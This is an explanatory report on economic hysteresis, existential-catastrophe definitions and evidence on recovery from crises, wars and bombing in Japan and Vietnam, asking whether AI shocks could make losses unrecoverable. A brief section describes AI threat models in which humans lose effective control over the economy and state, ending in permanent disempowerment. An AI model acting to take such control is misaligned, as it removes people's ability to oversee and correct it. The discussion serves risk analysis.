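# Whether AI-related shocks could permanently destroy economic capacity and make a disruption unrecoverable

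## What counts as permanent loss and as an unrecoverable disruption

Economic disruptions differ in how much they destroy and how long the damage lasts. Many recessions pass within a few years, but some financial crises and wars leave a country poorer for decades than it would otherwise have been. A separate literature on existential risk deals partly with an unprecedented event, a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which people never rebuild. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both subjects. It could disrupt employment and investment in ways economists already study, and writers on existential risk count it among the technologies that could end humanity's prospects.

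Economists call a loss permanent when output never returns to the path it was on before the shock. A country can suffer that kind of loss and still be richer twenty years later than it has ever been. "Permanent" is also used for an unrecoverable collapse, after which the country never again becomes richer than it was at its earlier peak. The two kinds of loss differ mainly in what happens to growth afterward.

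### Output, capacity and hysteresis

Output is what an economy produces in a given period, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Productive capacity is what the economy could produce with its people, equipment, knowledge and institutions in normal use, and economists call their estimate of it potential output. Output can fall without any loss of capacity. When customers stop buying cars, for example, a car plant produces less, but the plant, the workers and their skills remain. A flood that wrecks the plant reduces both output and capacity.

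*Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena of how recessions affect growth, illustrates the first of these cases with an analogy from the economist Milton Friedman. An elastic string is lightly glued to the underside of a rigid board. Someone plucks the string downwards at random points and with random force, and each time it springs back. The board stands for potential output, the string for actual output, and each pluck for a recession. In this model, a deeper recession leads to a bigger rebound, and no recession, however deep, changes potential output.

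Cerra and colleagues use "hysteresis" to mean that GDP depends on its own history of shocks, so that a temporary shock leaves a lasting mark. "Scarring" is the more recent name for the same thing. They also quote a formal version from work on unemployment in the 1980s. Suppose that this year's unemployment equals some fraction *a* of last year's, plus any new shock. If *a* is one half, a jump of four percentage points shrinks to two points after a year, then to one, then to half a point. If *a* is exactly one, all four points stay until another shock removes them. In the strict sense, hysteresis occurs only when *a* equals one, but many economists also use the term for damage that fades very slowly.

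The usual explanation is that a recession interrupts the activities that make an economy more productive. Firms cut research, young people miss the years in which they would have learned a job, and knowledge accumulates more slowly for a while. Growth then returns to its normal rate, but from a lower starting point. In some of the models in the same review, however, recessions leave the economy on a higher path by clearing out uncompetitive firms or freeing resources for research. A lasting loss also doesn't prove hysteresis, because output stays low if the original shock was itself permanent, and economists have long argued over how to distinguish a permanent shock from the lasting effect of a temporary one. Still, GDP in many advanced economies was clearly below its earlier trend a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, which is a large part of why economists returned to the subject.

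### From a level loss to years of delay

In a level loss, output stays a fixed percentage below its former path but grows as fast as before. Because growth continues, every level loss is equivalent to a delay whose length is easy to calculate.

Let output on the old path grow at a constant rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is e^(gt) times its starting value. A shock removes a share *L* of output, and growth then carries on at the same rate, so the damaged economy stands at (1 − L)e^(gt). It reaches the output that the old path would have had at time *t* some *d* years late, where

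(1 − L)e^(g(t + d)) = e^(gt), which gives d = −ln(1 − L)/g.

At 2% annual growth, losing 10% of output puts an economy about 5 years behind, losing half about 35 years, and losing 90% about 115 years.

| Share of output lost | Delay at 1% growth | Delay at 2% growth | Delay at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 29 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 35 years | 23 years |
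| 90% | 230 years | 115 years | 77 years |
| 99% | 461 years | 230 years | 154 years |

The economy also takes that many years to return to the output it had just before the shock. It returns to its old growth path only if it grows faster than before for a time. An economy that has lost 10% of its output and then grows at 3% a year instead of 2% closes the gap in about ten and a half years.

The size of a fall in output does not by itself make a disruption unrecoverable. A 90% fall would probably kill a great many people, and the 115-year recovery would be longer than almost anyone's life, but output would eventually return to its earlier level. By the same calculation, recovering from a 99% loss, which is far worse than anything in the crisis statistics, would take a little over two centuries, roughly the time since the early industrial revolution.

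With a permanent loss of growth, the gap keeps widening. If a shock leaves output unchanged at first but permanently cuts annual growth from 2% to 1%, then after 70 years the economy produces half of what it would have produced without the shock. It is then 35 years behind where it would have been, and it falls another half-year behind each year. In the long run, this is far worse than a one-off loss of 10%. Output still doubles over those 70 years, so this is not a collapse either.

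An economy never recovers if growth stops or if capacity falls below a critical threshold. With *g* at zero, the formula has no finite answer, and an economy below its former level stays there. The threshold is the level below which decline causes further decline and above which recovery leads to further recovery. As a hypothetical example, if a society needed 30% of its present capacity to keep its machines in repair and train the next generation of engineers, a 60% loss would set it back by about 46 years at 2% growth. An 80% loss would be permanent, because the remaining capacity could not maintain itself. The table is therefore weakest in its bottom rows, which assume that growth of 1, 2 or 3% continues after nearly everything that produced it has been destroyed. Whether it would is an empirical question that the formula cannot settle.

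### Existential catastrophe and unrecoverable collapse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of "existential risk" in 2002, defining it as a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares his wording with later versions. By 2012 his definition referred to the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is there because every species eventually goes extinct.

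*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. He divides existential catastrophes into those that leave a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation that survives in a form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he illustrates unrecoverable collapse with a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors can never rebuild and humanity lives by foraging from then on. The ruined environment largely explains why survivors as intelligent as their ancestors fail to repeat what their ancestors did.

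A civilisational collapse is not necessarily permanent. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. According to another entry on the forum, such a collapse is existential only if it is irreversible as well as global. The worldwide scope matters because when one country collapses, its neighbours still have the machines, the textbooks and the people who know how to use them.

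Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, counts nearly complete destruction as enough, even if some minor kinds of flourishing and a remote chance of recovery remain. He deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, which is hard to avoid because nobody living through a collapse could know that it was permanent. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, observers can never be certain at the time that an existential catastrophe has happened. One of her examples is a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced technological civilisation never re-emerging, a condition that depends on all of later history.

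The main alternative defines the catastrophe by expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed such a definition. Greaves leans the same way and specifies that an event qualifies if it removes more than some large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. She suggests that 90% would do for the fraction and that 50% would also be reasonable.

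Suppose, as a simplification, that a society that rebuilds after a collapse regains essentially its whole future and one that does not regains almost nothing. If the probability of recovery is *r*, the collapse destroys a share 1 − *r* of the expected value. At the 90% threshold, it counts as existential only if the chance of recovery is below one in ten, and at the 50% threshold, only if the chance is below one in two. A collapse with a one-in-five chance of recovery therefore counts at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold, and Greaves herself calls the choice between them somewhat arbitrary. At either threshold, "unrecoverable" is in practice a judgement about probability, so a society could recover from an event that rightly counted as an existential catastrophe when it happened.

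A loss can also become permanent before most people know it. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that technology has made impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably keeps hoping for liberation. The catastrophe dates from the takeover, even if people learn of it later. Ord treats slow damage similarly, dating a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects.

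### Which benchmark for recovery

People who disagree about whether a society has recovered are often using different benchmarks. The three in common use are the earlier level of output, the earlier path of output, and the ability to develop further. The economy that loses 10% of its output and goes on growing at 2% regains its earlier level in about five years but never returns to its earlier path. It keeps the ability to develop further throughout, so by the third benchmark it has nothing to recover from. A newspaper could truthfully report that this economy "never recovered", but a reader who had just finished Ord's book would wrongly take that to mean it had lost the ability to develop further.

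The benchmarks can also conflict in the opposite case, where output does not fall at all. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, anything that merely locked in the present state would be an existential catastrophe, and he gives an irrevocable renunciation of further technology as an example. In the terms of the table, *L* is zero and *g* is zero forever. On this view, perfect stability without the possibility of growth would belong in the same class as extinction, whereas a 90% loss with growth intact would be terrible but temporary. Many people will find that verdict strange, and it depends on giving great weight to potential that humanity has not yet realised.

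There is real dispute about how much worse a permanent loss is than a delay. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by Ord, treats the future of humanity as a curve of value over time, with the area under the curve measuring what is at stake. Ord takes about a million years as the lifespan of a typical species, and a delay of 115 years is roughly a hundredth of one per cent of that. An existential catastrophe removes nearly all of the remaining area, because it rules out any later recovery. This contrast depends on Ord's refusal to count a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Economists commonly do discount the future, for several reasons, and with even a modest discount rate the 115 years become most of what matters. Someone who rejects Ord's weighting can still distinguish delay from permanent loss, but will reach a different view of how much worse permanent loss is.

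For AI in particular, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adopts the third benchmark. It defines a collapse as irreversible when humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, so a society that rebuilt with different energy sources and forms of government would count as recovered. The paper treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. People could remain alive and prosperous in that state, and GDP could stay high.

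### Four routes from AI to lasting damage

An AI-related shock is a disruption that comes from AI systems themselves, from people using them, or from an economy's dependence on them, and it may be sudden or build up over years. There are four main routes by which such a shock might damage productive capacity:

- Attacks, errors or shared faults could break infrastructure such as power, communications and payment systems, on which the repair of everything else depends.
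- Rapid job displacement, or the bust of an investment boom in AI, could cut employment, spending and investment for long enough to leave scars.
- People who rely on AI could stop learning and passing on tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) and general knowledge (shared understanding that many people can use).
- Institutions could weaken, or humans could lose effective control over the economy and the state, so that nobody was able to organise a recovery.

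An AI hazard can cause damage without causing unrecoverable collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki list the steps that lead to collapse: a hazardous process has real effects, these spread widely, intervention fails, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and then preservation or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate the probability of all the steps occurring. Disempowerment may happen without a disaster, if people gradually hand over authority and the means of taking it back decay.

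Ord similarly told Fitch that mass unemployment from AI could be a risk factor, meaning that it could raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. He worried more about politics than lost output. Governments might be unsure how to support citizens without wages, tension between countries might become extreme, and the strain might produce new ideologies, as it did in the twentieth century.

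## Statistics on output after recessions and economic crises

Economists have measured output before and after hundreds of recessions, banking crises and wars, with some data going back to the late nineteenth century. Most estimates of the average lasting loss are between about 5% and 20% of output, and growth usually resumes at roughly its old rate. These are level losses, as defined above. How many of them are permanent is less certain, because a very slow return to the old path looks much like no return for decades.

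### Slow return or no return

The equation for unemployment in the previous section also works for output. Here *a* is the fraction of the gap between output and its old path that remains from one year to the next, so after *t* years a^t of the original gap is left.

| Value of *a* | Gap left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 1% | under 1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | under 1% |
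| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If *a* is 0.98, an economy that lost 10% of its output is still about 8% below its old path ten years later, though it will eventually return to that path. If the loss is permanent, the gap is still 10%. The two cases are hard to tell apart because new shocks also move output every year.

A series has a unit root when *a* is exactly one. Cerra and colleagues trace the modern debate to Nelson and Plosser, who in 1982 tested 14 long-run US economic series and could not reject a unit root in any except unemployment. The result supported theories in which recessions come from permanent changes in technology and weakened those in which they come from temporary changes in the money supply.

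The test assumes a unit root unless the data fit that assumption very badly. With a hundred annual observations, an estimate of *a* near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, which puts it less than two standard errors from one. Rejecting a unit root requires a gap of more than three, because estimates tend to come out too low when the true value is one. Nelson and Plosser could therefore easily have obtained their result from an economy that always returns slowly to its old path.

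Researchers who tried other methods on much the same US data got very different answers. Campbell and Mankiw estimated in 1987 that an unexpected 1% fall in output lowers the long-run forecast by about 1.5%, so the final loss would be larger than the first year's. Models that split output into a trend and a cycle put the long-run effect at about 0.6%. In 1988 Cochrane compared the variance of output growth over long and short periods. If every shock is permanent, shocks accumulate, and the variance of growth over twenty years should be about twenty times the variance over one year. If output returns to a trend, later growth offsets earlier shocks and the long-run variance is much smaller. Cochrane found a long-run variance roughly a third of what permanent shocks would produce. But when Cogley applied the same method to nine countries over 1871–1985, the average outside the United States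 was 1.16 times what permanent shocks would produce.

The result can depend on how many past years the equation includes. Christiano and Eichenbaum found that including few years favours a permanent effect, while including many favours a return to trend. Diebold and Senhadji, using long spans of US data, estimated that *a* is close to one but probably below it, which means a return to trend that could take decades. The 1930s and 1940s also strongly affect estimates from any long US series. Output stayed low for most of the 1930s and then rose sharply in the 1940s, which economists commonly attribute to military spending in the Second World War. Nobody knows how long the recovery would have taken without the war.

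### The American rebound

Early tests assumed that rises and falls in output were equally persistent. Beaudry and Koop dropped that assumption in 1993 by adding to the usual forecasting equation a measure of how far output was below its previous peak, which allowed for unusually fast growth after a deep fall. They estimated that large falls were much less persistent than rises or small falls, which is close to Friedman's string analogy.

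Piger, Morley and Kim (2005), in *Nonlinearity and the permanent effects of recessions*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that identifies recessions from output data alone. Its recession dates closely match the official US ones. The model allows for extra growth after a recession ends, and for the United States that growth was large enough to leave only a small permanent loss. Hamilton's 1989 model, which belongs to the same family but leaves out the extra growth, had implied that a typical US recession permanently lowers output by about 3%. Much of the disagreement about the United States therefore comes from whether the model allows for a rebound.

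Cerra and colleagues point out that the same rebound was very small in other countries. One likely reason is that US recessions between the Depression and 2008 were mostly shallow, while other countries suffered larger shocks. Another is policy. Cerra, Panizza and Saxena (2009), in *International Evidence on Recovery from Recessions*, report that monetary and fiscal stimulus and foreign aid raise growth more in a recovery year than in other years. Recoveries are slower in economies that are very open to trade, partly because government spending raises domestic output less there. The United States is large and relatively closed to trade, and it can usually borrow in a crisis, so its rebounds shouldn't be treated as typical. Even the United States didn't rebound this way after 2008. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, observe that the gap between actual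 and potential output closed because forecasters revised potential output down.

### Financial crises and deep recessions

The most influential estimates outside the United States come from Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008). They compared growth during and after crises with growth at other times in about 190 countries, then added up the differences to estimate the effect on the level of output. Output ended up about 5% lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, about 10% lower after a banking crisis, and about 15% lower when the two occurred together. Growth returned to its normal rate, but they found no significant rebound after financial crises, so output did not make up the loss in the period they could follow.

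Cerra and Saxena later extended this finding to recessions of every type, including those that follow small mistakes in domestic policy, using data from 1974 to 2012. They think it helps explain why poor countries have failed to catch up with rich ones. Poor countries have deeper and more frequent recessions, and if each one permanently lowers output by a few per cent, the losses accumulate even where growth between recessions is healthy. A series of moderate shocks could therefore do as much damage as one very large shock.

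Aikman, Drehmann and colleagues (2023), in *The scarring effects of deep contractions*, disagree about the milder cases. They used quarterly figures for 24 economies, 19 of them advanced, from 1970 to 2019, and avoided the question of unit roots altogether. Suppose output normally grows at a rate μ and a contraction permanently removes a share *d*. Average growth over the following *h* years, counted from just before the contraction, is then

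μ − d/h.

If output recovers fully from a contraction within ten years, average growth over that decade equals its normal rate. One study tested this by comparing ten-year growth from the start of each contraction with ten-year growth from all other dates. Contractions caused lasting output losses if they were deep enough to fall in roughly the worst fifth of annual growth rates, and deeper ones caused larger losses. Milder contractions had no detectable effect after ten years. After very severe contractions, output in an average advanced economy was still about 4.75% lower a decade later than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to losing nearly half a percentage point of growth each year.

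In this sample, financial crises did no more lasting damage to output than equally deep contractions with other causes, such as the recessions that followed the oil price rises and the fight against inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. This suggests that the depth of a slump predicts the lasting loss better than its cause does, which matters for shocks with no precedent. The tipping point in the recovery that the paper describes differs from the threshold in the previous section, below which decline causes further decline, because economies beyond the tipping point kept growing from a lower level.

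The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Most countries in the larger sample are poorer and have more volatile economies than those in the smaller one, so an ordinary recession there may be deep by the standards of rich countries. Ten years is also a short time for judging whether a loss is permanent. With *a* at 0.95, 60% of any gap would remain after ten years, even though the economy was still recovering.

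Regaining the income a country had before the crisis is a less demanding benchmark. Reinhart and Rogoff, whose work Cerra and colleagues review, found that after 100 systemic banking crises, income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier level, with a median of six and a half. In more than 40% of the cases, the economy began to recover and then shrank again.

### The losses after 2008

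The 2008 crisis was the largest natural test since the Depression. Laurence Ball's *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries* (NBER, 2014) compares official estimates of potential output for 23 countries made in May 2014 with those made in December 2007, which Ball extended to 2015. For the 23 countries together, potential output was 8.4% below the earlier path, a loss slightly larger than Germany's 8.2% share of their combined economy. In most countries, potential output had fallen almost as far as actual output.

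That last result is weaker evidence of lost capacity than it seems, because statisticians estimate potential output partly by smoothing actual output. Several bad years therefore lower the estimate even if the economy has lost no capacity. Aikman and colleagues add that comparing trends from before and after a contraction will nearly always show a permanent loss, because the method leaves out the contraction itself. They regard it as a way to measure permanent losses already known to exist.

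The largest losses Ball estimated, above 30%, were in Greece, Hungary and Ireland. Irish GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015 alone, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there, so GDP is no longer a good measure of what people in Ireland can produce. Hungary grew by around 4% a year in the second half of the 2010s, but even growth two percentage points above the old trend would take about eighteen years to close a 30% gap. Greek output was still well below its 2007 level in 2024, so Greece had not passed even the easiest test of recovery. A forecast of permanent loss was therefore reasonable for Greece, uncertain for Hungary and almost untestable for Ireland.

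### Wars and depressions

Much larger falls appear in data that include the world wars. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) studied consumer spending per person in 24 countries, from as early as 1890. They wanted to explain why shares earn so much more than government bills, which depends on how much investors have to fear from rare disasters. Their model estimates when each disaster began, how long it lasted and how much of the loss the country later regained, whereas earlier work had treated each disaster as a single, instantaneous and permanent drop.

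In the average disaster, consumption fell by about 30%, reached its lowest point after six years and then regained roughly half of the loss. It ended about 15% below its former path, which is a delay of eight years at 2% growth. The standard deviation of annual growth during a disaster was about 12 percentage points, several times the normal figure. Most of the disasters happened during the First World War, the Depression or the Second World War, but they also included Chile's collapses in the 1970s and early 1980s and South Korea's in the Asian financial crisis.

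These averages rest on the strong assumption that disasters have the same frequency, range of sizes and persistence in every country and period. Without it, there would be too few disasters to estimate anything. The sample also underrepresents the worst disasters, because it includes only countries with unbroken annual figures starting before the First World War, and states that broke down completely are unlikely to have kept such records.

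*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that output partially rebounded after civil wars, unlike after financial crises. Mueller (2012) showed that the paper misrepresented the effect of civil wars because of how it coded their start and end. With the coding corrected, an average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other crisis in the study.

Later work on wars of all kinds gives somewhat smaller averages. *The Economic Consequences of War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 135 conflicts in 115 countries over 75 years and found that GDP fell by 12% on average and had not recovered a decade later. Civil wars did more damage than wars between countries. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) used 150 years of data from 60 countries and found that GDP fell by close to 10% where the fighting took place, and that trading partners also suffered.

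Countries regained half their losses after the disasters of the early twentieth century but little after later wars. A likely reason is that the world wars ended in durable peace in many rich countries, whereas many later conflicts resumed. IMF research on post-1945 conflicts supports this explanation, finding that output rebounded where peace lasted, though often only modestly.

### Whether the crisis caused the loss

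All of these estimates compare actual output with an estimate of what output would have been without the downturn. If a crisis ends a boom and the estimate assumes that the boom would have continued, a return to normal output will look like damage. Aikman and colleagues checked for this by measuring growth from two and three years before each contraction began, and their results hardly changed. Cerra and Saxena also found that countries do not typically grow unusually fast before crises and recessions.

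A slowdown that was already under way is harder to rule out. In the United States, the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) had begun to slow before 2008, and Fernald and colleagues argued in 2017 that the crisis therefore explains little of the weak recovery. Cerra and colleagues concede that one recession in one country isn't conclusive, but they think productivity alone doesn't explain the record of the other advanced economies well. Recoveries in US employment would also have become slower even if recessions had done no lasting harm. For decades, women's entry into paid work had lifted employment during each recovery, and that lift faded as women's employment rates approached men's.

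Poor growth prospects can also cause a financial crisis, because loans go bad and banks fail when lenders learn that a country's future income will be lower than they thought. Cerra and Saxena's 2008 estimates for financial crises were robust to different assumptions about the direction of causation. Cerra and Saxena also found that growth forecasts before financial crises were too optimistic, so forecasters, at least, had not expected the slowdown. However, the sudden end of their optimism could itself set off a crisis.

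The cleanest evidence comes from falls in demand, because a cut in spending destroys no capacity directly, so any lasting loss must come from the slump itself. A standard method of separating demand from supply, introduced by Blanchard and Quah in 1989, assumes that changes in demand have no permanent effect on output, so economists using it could not look for one. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues allowed for such an effect in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (2025) and found that demand shocks with permanent effects were important in the United States, particularly in data starting in the 1980s.

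### How a slump reduces capacity

Furlanetto and colleagues estimate that recessions of this kind permanently lowered employment and investment but left output per worker largely unaffected. The damage came through more long-term unemployment and a smaller labour force, and it fell most heavily on the least productive workers. This suggests that American firms did not lose much know-how or fall far behind in technology, since either should have reduced output per worker. However, average output per worker ought to rise when the least productive workers leave, so an unchanged average could hide a small loss of efficiency.

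Studies of individual workers show why some do not return to work after a recession. People who lose their jobs, especially in a recession, earn less for years afterwards. Their skills fade, their knowledge of their old firm becomes useless, and employers treat an employment gap as a bad sign. People who graduate into a weak labour market also earn less for a long time. Yagan compared different parts of the United States after 2007–09, which removes the effect of national trends, and found that each extra percentage point of local unemployment during the recession later lowered the local employment rate by more than 0.3 percentage points.

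This damage can be reversed. The European unemployment of the 1970s and 1980s, which led economists to borrow the word "hysteresis", eventually fell substantially. Hotchkiss and Moore found that some of the harm to individual workers reverses in years when labour is scarce. Ball left open whether a strong expansion could restore lost potential output by encouraging investment and drawing people back to work.

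Firms that postpone buying equipment during a recession have less of it later, even after their spending returns to normal. New equipment often includes new technology, so these firms may also fall behind technologically. Cerra and colleagues cite three studies showing that spending on research and development falls in recessions. One of them, by Fatás, found that recessions have more persistent effects in countries with faster long-run growth. This is consistent with recessions briefly stopping whatever makes an economy grow, since a fast-growing country loses more for each year without growth. Fewer firms with new technologies may also form in a recession. The evidence for lost productivity is nevertheless more disputed than the evidence for lost jobs and equipment, and Furlanetto and colleagues' results suggest that lost productivity is the smaller part of the lasting damage in the United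 States.

In most models of these mechanisms, the damage stops growing when the slump ends, but there are exceptions in the data. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers found that more than two-thirds of recessions in advanced economies were followed by lower output than the old trend implied, and in some cases by lower growth as well. Ball estimated that in the countries the 2008 crisis hit hardest, potential output was also growing more slowly, so its gap from the old trend was still widening when he wrote. A few years of widening do not show that growth has fallen permanently, but they are a reason not to assume that every loss affects only the level of output.

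### Recessions in many countries at once

A country that falls into recession alone can later buy the machines and adopt the methods that other countries developed in the meantime. If all the large economies are in recession together, nobody may have developed them. Lasting losses should therefore be larger when recessions coincide.

The direct evidence for this is weak. In a sample of 187 recessions in 40 countries, the trend of output per working-age person was on average about 1.5 percentage points lower four years after output peaked. That loss did not vary significantly with how much a recession overlapped with recessions elsewhere. In the advanced economies, more synchronised recessions brought a larger fall in trend growth over the first two years, but growth recovered more strongly in the next two. Four years may be too short for a missing invention to show up in output. The method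 used to estimate the trend also tends to understate any break in it.

In those data, the average recession coincided with recessions in only about 12 of the other 39 countries at any one time. Even in 2008, some large economies kept growing, and other countries could export to them. Australia came through almost unharmed, partly because of government stimulus and strong exports to Asia.

The other samples also cover only countries that had a functioning world economy to trade with and learn from, so they give no direct estimate of how quickly a country would recover if its suppliers had collapsed as well. Countries that recovered from banking crises could borrow abroad or receive aid, and countries rebuilding after the Second World War could buy machinery from the United States, whose factories the war had left standing. Even in the 1930s, when trade shrank severely, the world kept its engineers,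 textbooks and working power stations.

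## Recovery after bombing, natural disasters and the loss of skilled people

A banking crisis damages employment, investment and skills together, so it is hard to tell from average outcomes across crises which of them recover. Other events damage mainly one kind of capacity. Bombs and storms destroy buildings and machines while most of the people survive, and expelling scientists removes their expertise but leaves their laboratories intact. Economists can study the aftermath of these events to compare how equipment and expertise recover.

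Such events also make causes easier to identify. Poor growth prospects can cause a banking crisis, but bombs mostly fall for military reasons. In August 1945 the crew carrying the second atomic bomb attacked Nagasaki because cloud hid their first target, Kokura. American planners spared Kyoto for its historical importance, and Sapporo was largely out of their bombers' range. Economists call an event a natural experiment when it strikes some places and misses others for reasons that have little to do with their economic future. Researchers can then use the places it missed to estimate how the damaged ones would otherwise have developed.

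### Bombed cities in Japan

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tracks the population of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Allied bombers targeted 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and about two-thirds of their productive capacity, killing some 300,000 people and leaving 40% of residents homeless. About 80% of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched.

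The test resembles the equation for unemployment given earlier. In simplified form,

population growth 1947–1960 = (*a* − 1) × population growth 1940–1947 + other influences,

where *a* is the share of the wartime shock that remained in 1960. If *a* is one, cities that shrank during the war grow no faster afterwards than the others, and the loss is permanent. If *a* is zero, later growth cancels the loss completely. Ordinary tests for a unit root are imprecise because they have to infer past shocks from the series itself. Davis and Weinstein knew when this shock came, and they had a measure of its size in each city from the number of deaths and ruined buildings per resident.

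They estimated *a* − 1 at −1.05, which puts *a* at about zero and means that the typical bombed city had regained its former relative size within 15 years of the war. When they also accounted for each city's prewar growth rate, the typical city had made up about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The margin of error for 1965 is wide enough that the data also fit a recovery of only 70%, but not a fully permanent loss.

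The cities recovered partly because most of the people they had lost had fled and could go home. In the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of the population. The atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and fear of radiation gave outsiders a reason to stay away. But both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most cities.

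Population is a limited measure of productive capacity, since a city can fill up with people who have little work. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained its share of the country's manufacturing and even the same industries it had before. The factories were gone, but many of the people who had run them, supplied them and bought from them remained, and they had good reason to start again in a trade they knew.

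People also had reasons to start again in the same place, since a harbour or a river plain is as useful after a raid as before it. Davis and Weinstein collected regional population estimates going back to the Stone Age and found that the ranking of Japan's regions by population density in 725 was already close to the 1998 ranking, with a correlation of 0.71. Geography can't explain everything, because Hiroshima rebuilt its flattened centre within about five years even though the outskirts had survived and stood on much the same land. People probably returned to the centre partly because they expected others to do so.

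### Vietnam and the poverty trap

Japan was an industrial country with a skilled workforce, but a very poor country might be unable to rebuild at all. People must eat before they can save. If bombing leaves them so poor that they consume nearly everything they produce, they cannot replace equipment as it wears out, and they become poorer still. This is a precise version of the threshold described earlier in this report.

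Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, set this out in a model. Let *k* be equipment per worker, and let output per worker be *Ak*^α, where *A* measures general efficiency and α is below one. Population grows at rate *n*, equipment wears out at rate δ, and nobody can live on less than *c*. Once people are saving only what is left after subsistence, equipment per worker stops growing if

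*Ak*^α ≤ (*n* + δ)*k* + *c*.

The right-hand side is the output needed to maintain the existing equipment, equip new workers to the same level, and keep everyone alive. Suppose that a worker produced 100 units before the war, that maintaining and extending the equipment took 20, and that α is one third, a common assumption. If subsistence takes 50 units, a country falls into the trap only after losing about 85% of its equipment. If subsistence takes 70 units, losing about half is enough. The same percentage of destruction therefore leaves a poor country much closer to the threshold than a rich one.

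Vietnam was a plausible candidate for permanent economic damage from bombing. American forces dropped at least three times as much ordnance by weight on Indochina as they had used in all of the Second World War. About 70% of what fell on Vietnam landed in a tenth of its districts, and in Quang Tri province only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. In 1976 Vietnam was among the fifteen poorest countries.

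Miguel and Roland compared 584 Vietnamese districts. Commanders chose targets for reasons that might also affect later prosperity, so the preferred estimates rely on each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. American and Soviet negotiators had set that border in 1954, and the heaviest bombing was near it. In 1999, when the national poverty rate was 41%, the estimated rate in a district with average bombing was less than one percentage point higher than in a district with none. The range of uncertainty runs from about two points lower to three and a half points higher. Miguel and Roland also found no significant damage to literacy or population density. Heavily bombed districts had better access to electricity, perhaps because the government had favoured them.

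The speed of the recovery is less certain, because there are hardly any reliable local figures for the 1970s and 1980s. In 1992–93, almost two decades after the war, the heavily bombed provinces still seem to have been somewhat poorer, though the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next ten years, consumption grew about one percentage point a year faster in a province with average bombing than in a province with none, and by 2002 the gap had closed. Quang Tri may be an exception. Its poverty was still high, and the estimates exclude its most heavily bombed district as an outlier.

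### Losses that local comparisons miss

The similarity between bombed and unbombed districts in Vietnam does not rule out a poverty trap. In Miguel and Roland's model, if workers and equipment can move freely, they spread out until every district has the same amount of equipment per worker. The whole country is then either in the trap or out of it, and in both cases bombed and unbombed districts look alike. A government can produce the same result by taxing undamaged districts to rebuild the others. Vietnam's government did put extra investment into heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s.

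Comparing bombed cities with other cities can miss a loss shared by the whole country. Suppose a country has two cities with 100 machines each, and bombing destroys 40 machines in one of them. If the owners then move machines until both cities have 80, a comparison between the cities finds no lasting damage, although the country has lost a fifth of its machines. Davis and Weinstein's results are open to the same objection because they concern each city's size relative to other Japanese cities.

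Evidence on whole countries is therefore essential, but it is much harder to interpret. Vietnam grew by about 6% a year from 1993 to 2003, which rules out a permanent national trap. In 2005 its income per person was still only $3,256, compared with $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. The war may explain some of that gap, but central planning is an obvious alternative explanation. Miguel and Roland also cite work by Organski and Kugler from around 1980, which found that countries returned to their pre-war growth trends 15 to 20 years after each world war. Averages from later conflicts, reviewed in the previous section, are less encouraging.

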